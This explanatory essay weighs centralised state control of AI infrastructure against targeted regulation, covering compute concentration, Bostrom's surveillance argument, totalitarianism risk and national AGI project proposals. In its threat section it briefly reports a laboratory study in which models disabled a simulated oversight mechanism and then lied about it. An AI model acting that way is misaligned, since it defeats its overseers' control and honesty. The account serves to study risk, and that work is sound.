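# Centralised State Control of Digital Infrastructure as a Response to AI Risk, Compared with Targeted Regulation

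## What centralised control and targeted regulation mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) depends on chips, buildings, cables, electricity and a fairly small number of companies, and a government that wants to reduce the dangers of AI can act on any of them. One broad approach, centralised control, gives a single authority broad discretionary power to monitor, direct, own or shut down this digital infrastructure. The other, targeted regulation, uses a statute to place duties on named actors, capabilities or uses, and courts can review how officials apply it. People who favour centralised control usually want to give the power to the security state, meaning a government's military, intelligence, police and emergency agencies, with their secrecy and special powers.

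Most of the dispute concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Lawmakers have tended to define it by compute, the processing power used to train or run a model. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. A 2023 US executive order set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, according to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), a study of how a government might run its own AI programme. The next administration repealed the order in January 2025. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability, with no fixed threshold, because the boundary keeps moving. Officials can check a compute threshold against a company's records, but it becomes outdated as developers learn to do more with less compute. A capability test stays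 current, but somebody has to judge which models meet it, which gives officials more discretion.

### The layers and who owns them

Frontier models run on specialised chips that very few companies can make. LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy*, a legal primer for US lawmakers, puts NVIDIA's share of AI chip design at 80–95% and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's share of advanced chip production at about 90%. The Dutch company ASML supplies all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. Governments already intervene in this supply chain through export controls, which forbid giving goods, software or technical knowledge to foreign persons without a licence.

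The chips sit in data centres, whose owners use them or rent them out as cloud services. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The estimate is approximate because it misses some owners and converts different chips into one unit by their peak speed. Renting is about as concentrated. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* puts the combined share of Amazon, Google and Microsoft at 67% of business spending on cloud infrastructure. Epoch AI also reports that even OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading model developers, have depended almost entirely on these large companies for compute. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the United States held 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest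 known clusters in 2025, and China held 15%.

Networks connect the data centres to each other and to users. Telecommunications companies own much of this layer, and the big cloud companies own a growing share. It has chokepoints such as the Red Sea, where seventeen submarine cables carry most of the data traffic between Europe, Asia and Africa, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*. Electricity comes from utilities and grid operators, though many data centres also keep diesel generators or gas turbines on site.

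Models are the top layer. Private companies produced 91% of notable models in 2025, according to the United Nations panel. A developer that keeps its model's parameters private can monitor how customers use the model and cut them off. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) stresses that no one can recall such a model after release and that users can remove its safeguards fairly easily. Over 100 experts contributed to the report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

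Power over AI is already concentrated, mostly in private hands. A government that wants to control the lower layers has to deal with perhaps a dozen companies, which makes control look feasible. Published model weights are the main exception, because copies can be stored on machines that no cloud company runs.

### Three kinds of threat

Misuse is harm done by people who deliberately use AI for attacks or crime. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose models in cyberattacks, and that an AI agent in one competition found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The report's evidence predates December 2025, so that figure is more likely to understate than overstate what current models can do. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) argues that AI might let one motivated person do what used to take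 a team of experts.

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Bengio's team reasons that a system would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a deployment that gives it the chance. In a laboratory experiment, researchers gave models a goal and told them to reach it "at all costs"; some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. Because the instruction largely encouraged this behaviour, the experiment is better evidence of ability than of tendency. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. The team judged that the systems available in 2025 could not yet cause it, but that judgement does not cover later models.

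Rivalry between states is dangerous because AI could upset the balance of power and set off a military escalation. This rivalry has already made data centres targets. In March 2026, Iranian drones or missiles hit three Amazon data centres, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain, interrupting banking, payments and delivery apps across the region. Iran's Fars news agency said Iran chose the Bahrain site because such centres support enemy military and intelligence work. Kahn notes that the US military runs some of its computing on Amazon's cloud, but it is not publicly known whether the strikes affected it.

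Grey and Segerie treat racing between competitors as an amplifier that makes every other risk worse, because it pushes developers to deploy before they have tested enough. They would not put rivalry on the same footing as misuse, but it seems right to describe it both ways. State control can be a response to rivalry and can also cause it. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes how the closer Washington draws its AI companies to its security agencies, the more reason Beijing has to treat them as part of a national-security project and respond in kind.

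The three threats come from different groups. Misuse could come from any of millions of users, loss of control from a handful of developers, and rivalry from foreign governments that domestic law does not bind. A measure that works well against one can therefore do nothing about the others.

### The range of state involvement

The Cairo Review places nationalisation at the far end of a continuum. In its account, a government first monitors what companies are doing, then gains the right to give or refuse permission, and then uses their models in defence and intelligence. Outright seizure comes only after those stages prove inadequate or a crisis occurs. A more detailed scale has eight steps.

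1. In voluntary agreements, developers promise to test their models or share them with officials, and no law compels them. US developers have made commitments of this kind to the White House and work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing centre, as OpenAI points out.
2. Disclosure duties oblige companies to publish or report certain facts. California's SB 53, for instance, makes large frontier developers publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents.
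3. Audits let outsiders check what companies disclose. At present the companies largely design their own safety evaluations, and government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share, the United Nations panel found.
4. Licensing requires permission in advance. One proposal that LawAI describes would stop cloud providers from hosting a training run above a compute threshold until the government had approved it, much as regulators do in aerospace and nuclear energy. LawAI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* separates licences for hardware, for creating frontier systems and for spreading them, and expects a full regime to need substantial new legislation.
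5. Compulsory monitoring of compute makes the owners of chips and data centres report who is using them. It could include identity checks on cloud customers, a register of large clusters, or components on the chips themselves that reveal big training runs.
6. A power to halt systems lets officials stop a training run or withdraw a model, as the US government did in June 2026 when it directed Anthropic to restrict access to its model Fable 5. A cloud provider can enforce such an order at once, in the way that a bank freezes an account.
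7. State ownership puts companies, or a single national project, under direct government command. Formal seizure may be unnecessary. Hastings-Woodhouse observes that the Defense Production Act, a US law of 1950 on industrial mobilisation, might let a president claim so much compute for a government project that no private company could train a frontier model. Whether the Act stretches that far without Congress or the courts is a matter of dispute.
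8. Surveillance of the whole population reaches everybody, whether or not they work on AI. It relies on bulk surveillance, which means collecting data on a whole population and searching it later, as opposed to watching identified suspects. The aim is preventive policing: monitoring people so closely that the authorities can stop a dangerous act before anyone carries it out. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has put forward the hypothesis that some future technology could be destructive enough to make this necessary.

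The order is approximate. An identity check on cloud customers ranks one step above a licence but burdens a company less. A government can also own part of a company without running it, as the United States does with the chipmaker Intel.

### Where the line runs

A measure's strictness is a poor guide to whether it is centralised or targeted, because it indicates little about how much power an official holds. Breadth, discretion and review by courts are better indicators. Breadth is the number of people, machines and purposes that a power reaches. Discretion is how far officials can decide without following a rule that someone else set in advance. Review means that a court can examine the decision, see the evidence for it and overturn it.

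A law can be strict and still be targeted. For example, a statute might require a licence to train any model above a published threshold, list the tests the model must pass, give the agency 90 days to answer with reasons, and allow an appeal. It would be targeted even if the agency refused every applicant and wiped out billions in investment. By contrast, suppose a security agency could cut any customer off from cloud computing whenever it thought national security required it, without giving reasons. That power would be centralised even if the agency used it only once in ten years, because no company could know in advance what would trigger it or contest it afterwards. LawAI warns that officials might use authority of roughly this kind against companies the governing party dislikes, or use access to compute as leverage for purposes unrelated to AI safety.

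Some measures are harder to classify as targeted or centralised. Rules on chips tend to have broad effects even when they are narrowly drafted, because the same chip can train a weapons model or run a climate model, and the rule affects both uses. A register of large computing clusters looks targeted if a civilian regulator keeps it for a purpose fixed in statute, and much less so if intelligence agencies may search it for any purpose. Emergency powers, which a government may use only in a declared or claimed crisis and under weaker checks than usual, can quickly turn an ordinary regulation into centralised control. Roughly, the first three steps on the scale are nearly always targeted, while state command of AI companies and surveillance of the whole population are centralised however carefully a legislature drafts them. Licensing, monitoring and the power to halt can be either.

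Courts can be too slow to review emergency orders in advance. A cyberattack on a power grid, for example, may be over before a judge has read the file. A statute can instead let officials act at once and make their order lapse within days unless a court confirms it. This preserves speed while ruling out secret or open-ended orders.

### Four tests

The same four questions apply to every measure on the scale: does it work against the threat, what does it cost, who could abuse it, and could anyone undo it?

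Effectiveness depends as much on enforcement as on design. LawAI asks whether anyone can observe compliance, whether an agency has the authority, skill and budget to act, and whether the penalties deter violations. Controls on compute also depend on dangerous capabilities continuing to require a lot of it.

The burdens of a measure include expense, delay, lost research, and reduced privacy and liberty, and it matters who bears them. Preventive rules fall first on developers and then on their customers, while rules that act after the event leave victims to bear the harm and go to court. Any measure also has to compete with spending on resilience, which is a society's ability to absorb an attack or failure and recover, whoever caused it. Where there is a choice, LawAI prefers strengthening defences to restricting capabilities, partly because restrictions often need centralised power to enforce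 them.

Room for abuse covers deliberate misuse of a power by those who hold it, and function creep, the use of a power or dataset for purposes other than the one that justified it. Doing nothing also carries risk. The United Nations panel warns that the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries could itself weaken democratic accountability.

Some harms are permanent, which is a reason to act early, but legal regimes are also hard to reverse. The World Internet Conference wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, and to keep a means of shutting a system down, wherever the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse. Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments find it difficult and costly to change course once they have committed to one kind of regulation. They want governments to spend heavily now on expertise,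 information and flexible legal authority, and to hold back the heavier rules until the need is clear. This approach depends on enough warning, because a danger that arrives faster than officials can recognise it could do permanent harm before the heavier rules are in place.

### What each kind of evidence can show

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds solid data on harms from AI-generated media and on cybersecurity, whereas the case for risks from future capabilities rests on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. This is a problem because the gravest risks, which could justify the strongest powers, are also the least certain.

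No single kind of evidence on the remedies answers all four questions. A theoretical argument can show what would have to be true for a policy to be right, but not whether it is true. An engineering study can establish, for example, that a device reports a chip's location, or how easily an owner could defeat it, but not how officials would behave once they had the device. Evaluations of existing programmes give more direct evidence of effectiveness because they can compare what a programme found with what ordinary methods would have found, though the agency that runs the programme usually holds the records.

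Case histories are the best source on abuse and reversibility because they follow a power over years, but writers can choose cases that suit their argument. Winter and Bullock contrast the hands-off American policy towards the early internet, which they think has aged well, with a 1992 law on home audio taping that personal computers soon made obsolete. A writer who favoured early regulation could find a pair of cases that pointed the other way. Statistics across many countries reduce that problem, but governments tend to declare emergencies when things are already going badly, so a link between emergency rule and later repression does not prove that emergency rule caused the repression. Current policy concerns AI directly and shows what governments are willing to do. However, most of the laws and orders involved are less than two years old, which is too recent to tell whether they have prevented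 anything.

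## The argument for universal surveillance against catastrophic technology

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) makes the most developed argument for monitoring a whole population. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and the rest have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

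Bostrom's main illustration is an imaginary history in which the physicist Leo Szilard realises in 1933 that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and a piece of glass. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In the imagined case, Szilard could not persuade colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why. A government could shut physics departments, but the displaced physicists would wonder about the reason and some of them would work it out. After the first few cities were destroyed, the authorities would confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes, pay informers and perhaps execute people on the spot for possession. Bostrom calls this the optimistic version, and in his pessimistic version order collapses altogether.

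### The hypothesis

Bostrom claims that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain capabilities "that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. As a share of population, 15% is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu.

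The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is now. It has three features:

- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make a crime virtually impossible, even a crime that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- **Limited global governance.** States have no dependable way to solve problems that need them all to cooperate, especially when vital security interests are at stake.
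- **Diverse motivations.** Many people and governments act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom regards it as an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

He distinguishes four ways in which a technology could make the world vulnerable, and surveillance of individuals helps with some much more than others.

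| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | Would watching individuals help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | "Easy nukes": the battery, metal and glass | Yes, it is the main remedy |
| 2a | Powerful actors, usually states, gain a strong incentive to cause mass destruction | "Safe first strike": the nuclear power that attacks first survives almost unharmed | Little, and it might make matters worse |
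| 2b | Very many people gain from a slightly harmful act, and the harms add up | "Worse global warming": a rise of 15 or 20°C instead of 3°C | Seldom, because officials can usually penalise offenders afterwards |
| 0 | A technology carries a hidden danger that nobody intended to release | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment turns the planet into strange matter | No, though more caution by the inventors might |

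In Type 1, the harder a technology is to use, the more destructive it must be to end civilisation. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could release a pathogen that killed billions, civilisation would probably last only a few years.

Bostrom names AI as one possible source of a first-strike advantage. He also puts a race to build superintelligent machines under Type 2a, because the leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone less careful. Watching ordinary citizens would not change that choice. The argument for universal surveillance is therefore much stronger for misuse of AI than for loss of control or rivalry between states.

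### Why Bostrom arrives at policing and global governance

He considers four possible responses: restricting technological development, changing people's motives, extremely effective preventive policing, and effective global governance.

Bostrom thinks stopping technology in general is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe, because it would mean stopping nearly all inventive work everywhere. He favours what he calls differential technological development, in which researchers and funders slow down dangerous technologies, such as cheaper ways to enrich uranium, and speed up protective ones, such as systems for spotting disease outbreaks. This delays the danger but does not remove it if attack keeps a lasting advantage over defence.

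Changing people's motives looks weak because very few people could be enough to devastate civilisation. Bostrom suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce Type 1 risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows how many such people it would take. It might be one, if that person could kill more than a billion, or over a thousand, if each could kill a million. Bostrom therefore spreads the probability evenly across orders of magnitude. Halving the residual reduces it by about 0.3 of an order of magnitude (log₁₀ 2), so if the uncertainty spans three or four orders, the outcome changes in only 7.5–10% of cases.

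Secrecy, control of materials, deterrence and greater caution each have gaps too. Scientists elsewhere can rediscover a secret, the materials may be widely available, and the threat of prison does not deter someone who is willing to die. The remaining options are preventive policing, which restrains individuals, and global governance, which restrains states, and some cases need both. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a country that declined to monitor its citizens would endanger everybody else. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters terrorists, even if it is well run and refuses because its constitution protects privacy.

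### The freedom tag

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what intensive policing might involve. In this scenario, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, and AI software classifies the wearer's movements and the objects nearby. If something looks suspicious, the software sends the feed to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or dispatch police or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover them, as they do in most indoor spaces. The software blurs intimate body parts and can withhold names and faces until an investigation requires them, and both AI and human supervisors watch the officers. Encrypting a phone or computer does not prevent monitoring, because the cameras record the screen. Bostrom chose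 the Orwellian names to remind readers of the ways a government could use such a system.

He calculates that monitoring the entire world would take less than 1% of world output if the cost fell to around $140 per person per year, or about $1.1 trillion a year for eight billion people. The $140 is a price at which the scheme would be affordable, not an estimate based on the cost of cameras, data storage and officers. He adds that the system might save money overall by reducing ordinary crime, if it worked as advertised.

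Bostrom has substantial reservations. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion or let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone, and people who feel they are always being recorded may become guarded and conventional. A world government that fell to a bad ideology might never allow an alternative. Bostrom says little about how to weigh these dangers and gives no overall verdict. He claims only to have found one reason for stronger policing and global governance, and says the strength of that reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true.

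Bostrom stresses that a panopticon would take many years to build, while governments might have only days of warning, for example if a laboratory published a result and a blogger explained how anyone could use it to kill on a large scale. Governments might therefore build the capacity early and leave it mostly switched off. Bostrom admits that this amounts to "turnkey totalitarianism", which is risky even if nobody intends to use it.

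### The argument in steps

Bostrom stops short of recommending universal surveillance. Anyone who wants to get from his hypothesis to that recommendation needs something like this:

1. Mass destruction will become so cheap that one person or a small group can carry it out, and a few people will want to.
2. Defences will not keep up, so even a few successful attacks would do intolerable damage.
3. Monitoring everyone would stop nearly all of these people in time, and nothing narrower would.
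4. The people who run the monitoring would not use it to do comparable harm.
5. Governments should therefore build the capacity for universal monitoring, and should do so before the danger is in plain view.

### Will destruction become cheap, and will defence lag?

The prediction that destruction would become easier is older than Bostrom's paper. In the foreword to *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Ćirković, 2008), the cosmologist Martin Rees wrote that biological and cyber expertise would become accessible to millions, and that an attack might then need only someone with the mindset of an arsonist, rather than an organisation. He expected to see this within ten to twenty years. AI is spreading some attack skills, especially in hacking. But a black ball, by Bostrom's definition, would have to kill over a billion people or halve the world economy for a decade, and wider access to hacking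 tools does not show that one exists.

Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, takes the possibility seriously in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), where he calls cheap, simple and immensely destructive methods "recipes for ruin". He calculates that the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000 as electricity, a small part of the expense of a nuclear weapon. The difficulty of obtaining the materials protects the world, and that difficulty depends on facts of physics and chemistry that could have been different. He contrasts the Vulnerable World Hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that humanity is extremely unlikely ever to reach capabilities that make its own end nearly inevitable. Nielsen doubts that anyone can test either hypothesis in the usual way, since both concern all possible future technologies. He also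 notices that people's views tend to follow their professional training, so that a physicist who has studied chain reactions expects nasty surprises from nature more than an economist does.

Milan Ćirković, a Belgrade astronomer and co-editor of the 2008 collection, objects to the urn metaphor itself. In a reply to Bostrom, *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he argues that technologies grow out of neighbouring technologies in ways that experts can trace, much as a mechanic knows which parts of a car are likely to fail. Researchers should therefore map the space of possible technologies, find the black balls and leave them where they are. This would be cheaper and far less intrusive than watching everybody. But a good map could also guide attackers. Nielsen recounts how Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told an interviewer that he knew a way of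 making a crude bomb so simple that he would not describe it. A physicist who read the interview then produced a design. In that case a published hint was nearly enough, and the remaining obstacle was control over plutonium.

The claim about defence is even harder to assess in general. Bostrom allows that a period of vulnerability ends once protection becomes affordable, but he thinks this may never happen for nuclear weapons. Nielsen points out that a technology's danger depends on its surroundings. Fire threatens a city much less if it has fire-resistant buildings and a fire brigade, and a virus that would devastate one population may die out in another that has immunity. On this view, societies can change how dangerous an invention is after it leaves the urn by investing in defences, although markets tend to supply too little safety because much of the benefit goes to people who have not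 paid for it. Nielsen suggests correcting this by taxing harmful technologies, possibly including an AI danger tax. The premise that defence will lag could therefore hold for engineered pathogens and fail for software, or the reverse, and government spending would affect whether it holds.

### Could monitoring stop a determined few?

Bostrom says the feasibility of surveillance depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, whether anyone could observe the preparations, and whether they look different from innocent behaviour. Telling the two apart is a serious problem when dangerous people are rare.

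Suppose that a detector is right 99% of the time, for dangerous and harmless people alike, and that it scans 330 million people, roughly the population of the United States. If 330 of them are dangerous, it flags 327 of those. It also flags 1% of everyone else, which is about 3.3 million innocent people. The chance that a flagged person is dangerous is

327 ÷ (327 + 3,300,000) ≈ 0.0001

or about one in 10,000. The detector is accurate, but only one person in a million is dangerous, so its few mistakes about harmless people far outnumber its successes. Bostrom thinks that after losing several great cities the public would accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. This detector would produce about 10,000.

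A defender of the freedom tag can answer that officers review what the software flags. If their review is also 99% accurate, and its errors are independent of the software's, it leaves about 33,000 innocent people and 323 plotters, a ratio close to Bostrom's hundred to one. A third such check would leave roughly equal numbers of each. Independence is a strong assumption, though, because a chemistry teacher whose shopping looks suspicious to the software may look suspicious to an officer for the same reason. At ten minutes per flag, a single round of review would also take 550,000 hours.

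Missed plotters matter more than false alarms if one attacker can kill a billion people. With a 1% chance of missing each plotter, the probability of catching all 330 is 0.99³³⁰, which is less than 4%. To have a 90% chance of catching them all, the detector would need to find each one with a probability of about 99.97%. Each added filter makes this harder because it lets a few more plotters go. Universal monitoring therefore looks most useful where civilisation could survive three attacks but not three hundred, as with "easy nukes". Even very good monitoring would probably fail against an uncontainable pathogen that anyone could make.

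These numbers are invented, and a system that watched for a distinctive act, such as assembling a bomb, might do much better than 99%. Measured results from real surveillance programmes are a better guide to what such systems achieve. But the effect of rarity does not depend on these numbers, and it is a reason to search where dangerous people are less rare.

If a regulator applied the same detector to 1,000 large compute customers, 10 of whom were dangerous, the detector would flag about 10 dangerous customers and about 10 of the 990 harmless ones, so half of its flags would be right. The regulator could investigate 20 companies properly, and each would have lawyers and a chance to explain itself. The 50% figure depends on the assumption that one customer in 100 is dangerous. If only one in 1,000 were, about one flag in 11 would be right, which is still far better than one in 10,000.

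The reply is that if 10 of the 330 dangerous people rent large amounts of compute, a regulator who checks only those renters never looks at the other 320. Some of them might run an open-weight model on their own machines, and others might not need AI at all. Bostrom makes the same point about controls on materials, which work well until the ingredients are widely available. Even so, he suggests that a practical effort to protect civilisation might sensibly begin with narrow measures, such as background checks for staff in certain laboratories, stricter identity checks by biotechnology suppliers, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that fewer people own the machines. He warns that such measures cover only some scenarios, and perhaps only for a while.

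The argument for watching everyone is only as strong as the argument that a person can do something dangerous without going through a bottleneck that few people use. Training a frontier model currently requires going through such a bottleneck, but running a published model does not.

### Would the monitors stay benign?

The economist Bryan Caplan described the opposing danger, totalitarianism, eleven years before Bostrom's paper, in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He asks why the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century did not last longer. Stalin and Mao were secure while millions starved, so he does not think poor performance was the reason. He argues that the Soviet and Chinese systems softened when the old leaders died and their successors no longer wanted to sacrifice lives and wealth to maintain them. Many officials had lost faith because they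 could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could prevent such comparisons by isolating itself, but it would then fall behind its rivals.

A totalitarian world government would escape this dilemma. It could stagnate safely because it would have no freer neighbours for its people to envy and no rivals to fall behind. Caplan estimated a 5% chance that such a government will emerge within a thousand years and last at least a thousand more. His estimate is 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and 25% if it falls to one. He acknowledges that these are guesses, meant to clarify the disagreement. In a post on Econlib (2008), he added that he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility.

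Caplan's argument bears much more directly on global governance than on the freedom tag. He doubted that better surveillance would make totalitarianism last longer, because regimes had kept whole nations in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. In his view, the threat to these regimes came from secret sceptics inside the ruling party, whom cameras would not expose. That argument seems weaker now, because software might identify the sceptics by analysing years of officials' conversations. Caplan himself worried about brain scans that could identify them.

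He concedes that if humanity is doomed without drastic action, a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil, but he objects that people have often called a problem intolerable when patience would have served them better. By his estimates, moving from the present number of countries to one adds about 25 percentage points to the risk of lasting totalitarianism. If that outcome is as bad as the devastation of civilisation, world government is worth having only if it cuts the risk of devastation by at least as much. Somebody who thinks the vulnerable world hypothesis is probably true could expect a cut that large, but not somebody who gives it a 10% chance.

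Bostrom suggested to Caplan in correspondence that a democratic world government might guard against totalitarianism better than the present system does. Caplan replied that any world government would begin as a democracy, and that the danger was its later decay, when no free country would remain outside it. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* similarly argues that people harmed by such a government could not leave for somewhere better. In defence of surveillance, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* argues that a careful project begun in calm times might forestall a worse one begun in panic.

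Better design might also help. Bostrom describes a system that works only if several independent parties give permission, and in which each official sees only the information they need. Nielsen calls for research into "provably beneficial surveillance", by which he means surveillance with very strong guarantees, mathematical where possible, that it protects liberty as well as life. He observes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about most citizens, but does relatively little harm. The comparison is only partly reassuring. Apple cannot imprison anybody, as Nielsen recognises, and its customers can buy another phone, whereas nobody could opt out of the freedom tag and the agency that ran it would have police.

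80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* accepts that totalitarians could capture institutions built to stop the misuse of technology, but says this is not particularly likely, partly because citizens would resist. Universal surveillance would weaken that safeguard by letting a government find the organisers of resistance early.

Intrusive monitoring might also create some of the people it is meant to catch. Ćirković hypothesises that totalitarianism radicalises a significant part of the apocalyptic residual. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after Red Guards kill her father. A novel is not evidence of how often this happens, but if only one in 10,000 of the 3.3 million innocent people whom the detector flagged became dangerous as a result, they would add another 330 to the original 330. By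 Bostrom's logarithmic reasoning, this doubling would raise the risk only modestly, so the effect would have to be much larger to defeat the case for monitoring by itself.

Ćirković nonetheless thinks that Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, misunderstand Bostrom, because Bostrom's measures increase the potential for totalitarianism only in proportion to the threat. This defence works only if somebody measures the threat correctly, and security agencies may not be well placed to do so. Sears (2020), in *Existential security*, warns that treating dangers to humanity as matters of national security could make those dangers worse.

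In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) use the term "response risk" for remedies that do more harm than good. They argue that the study of human extinction has developed around the values of a small, unrepresentative group, whose usual definition of existential catastrophe includes a failure to reach technological maturity. This criticism applies less to *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which measures catastrophe in deaths and lost output. Their concern about who decides still applies, and they want a wider public to deliberate over which risks are worth taking. For some technologies, that would raise Szilard's dilemma again, because officials who explained the threat well enough for the public to judge it would also spread dangerous information.

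## The argument for putting AI development under state command

Universal surveillance is mainly a response to misuse. People who worry more about loss of control, or about rivalry between states, have proposed that a government should own, merge or direct the few organisations that build frontier AI. Most of the proposals concern the United States, and they focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does nearly all mental work at least as well as people, and superintelligence, which would do it far better. Some proponents want the state to build superintelligence first, while others want the state to stop anyone from building it.

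### A project to race and a power to halt

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicts that some form of government AGI project will exist by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He expects an arrangement like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing, perhaps a joint venture between cloud companies, AI developers and the government, in which the researchers need not become government employees.

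Aschenbrenner presents this mainly as a forecast, though he also calls the project the only sane option. The forecast does little to support the recommendation, since governments often do things that turn out badly. He expects the government to act late and clumsily, as he thinks it did at the start of the Covid pandemic.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, makes a similar proposal in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). All 12 members approved the report, whose first recommendation is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The government would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would give AI supplies a "DX rating", which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others. These steps offer money and priority rather than state ownership, and neither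 concerns safety. The commission's definition of AGI covers both systems as good as humans and systems that surpass the sharpest minds at every task, so it is unclear what the programme would have to build to win. A freelance journalist who writes the Obsolete Newsletter, on AI and geopolitics, called the evidence behind the recommendation "threadbare".

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) analyse and reject a US national project. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction unless researchers first learn to control it. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, and eventually to use it to impose a global "Halt". They rate this plan and three alternatives on four risks.

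| Scenario in Barnett and Scher | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting authoritarian rule or other bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation of private companies | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Rival states threaten to sabotage each other's AI | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

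The ratings are the pair's own judgements. A reader who thinks advanced AI will be fairly easy to control would lower the first rating for the national project, but would still have to consider the risks of war and lock-in. Even the favoured plan gets only a medium rating for lock-in, because a worldwide halt also needs strong central authority.

### Four reasons that lead to different policies

Advocates of state command often combine four reasons for it: to secure model weights, to end the race between firms, to give the state the authority to stop development, and to gain a military advantage. Only the last requires a country to race other countries.

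Anyone who copies a model's weights, or parameters, has the model. Aschenbrenner thinks this is almost enough by itself to require a government project, because an American lead is worth nothing if Chinese spies can copy the weights. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that Chinese agents have almost certainly penetrated every frontier laboratory in the United States. Outsiders cannot check this, but the weaker claim that companies cannot keep out a determined state has better support. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that stopping such thefts may be impossible without government help. Belfield reported in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) that no company yet met the third of RAND's five security levels, the level that should stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders.

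The need for security does not mean that the government has to run the companies. Belfield suggests security rules that tighten as models improve, with intelligence agencies helping at the highest security levels. Aschenbrenner replies that real protection would require extreme vetting, constant monitoring of researchers, limits on their freedom to leave, and physical defence of data centres. Governments already impose some of these measures on private defence contractors, so the security argument supports close state involvement more clearly than it supports a merger.

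Competition between firms also weakens the safety rules they set for themselves. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it. A single project could set one list of danger signs that require a pause, without the risk of being overtaken by a domestic competitor.

Aschenbrenner wants a merged project to be able to "spend some of our lead" on safety. Suppose the leading American company is two months ahead of its nearest American rival and nine months ahead of the best Chinese developer. Acting alone, it can pause for two months before it loses first place, while a merged American project could pause for nine. If spies have taken the weights, however, the lead over China is close to zero, and any pause lets the Chinese developer move ahead. Security and an end to racing therefore depend on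 each other. The merger could also shrink the nine-month lead. Barnett and Scher warn that a US project might draw China into an arms race or lead it to threaten sabotage.

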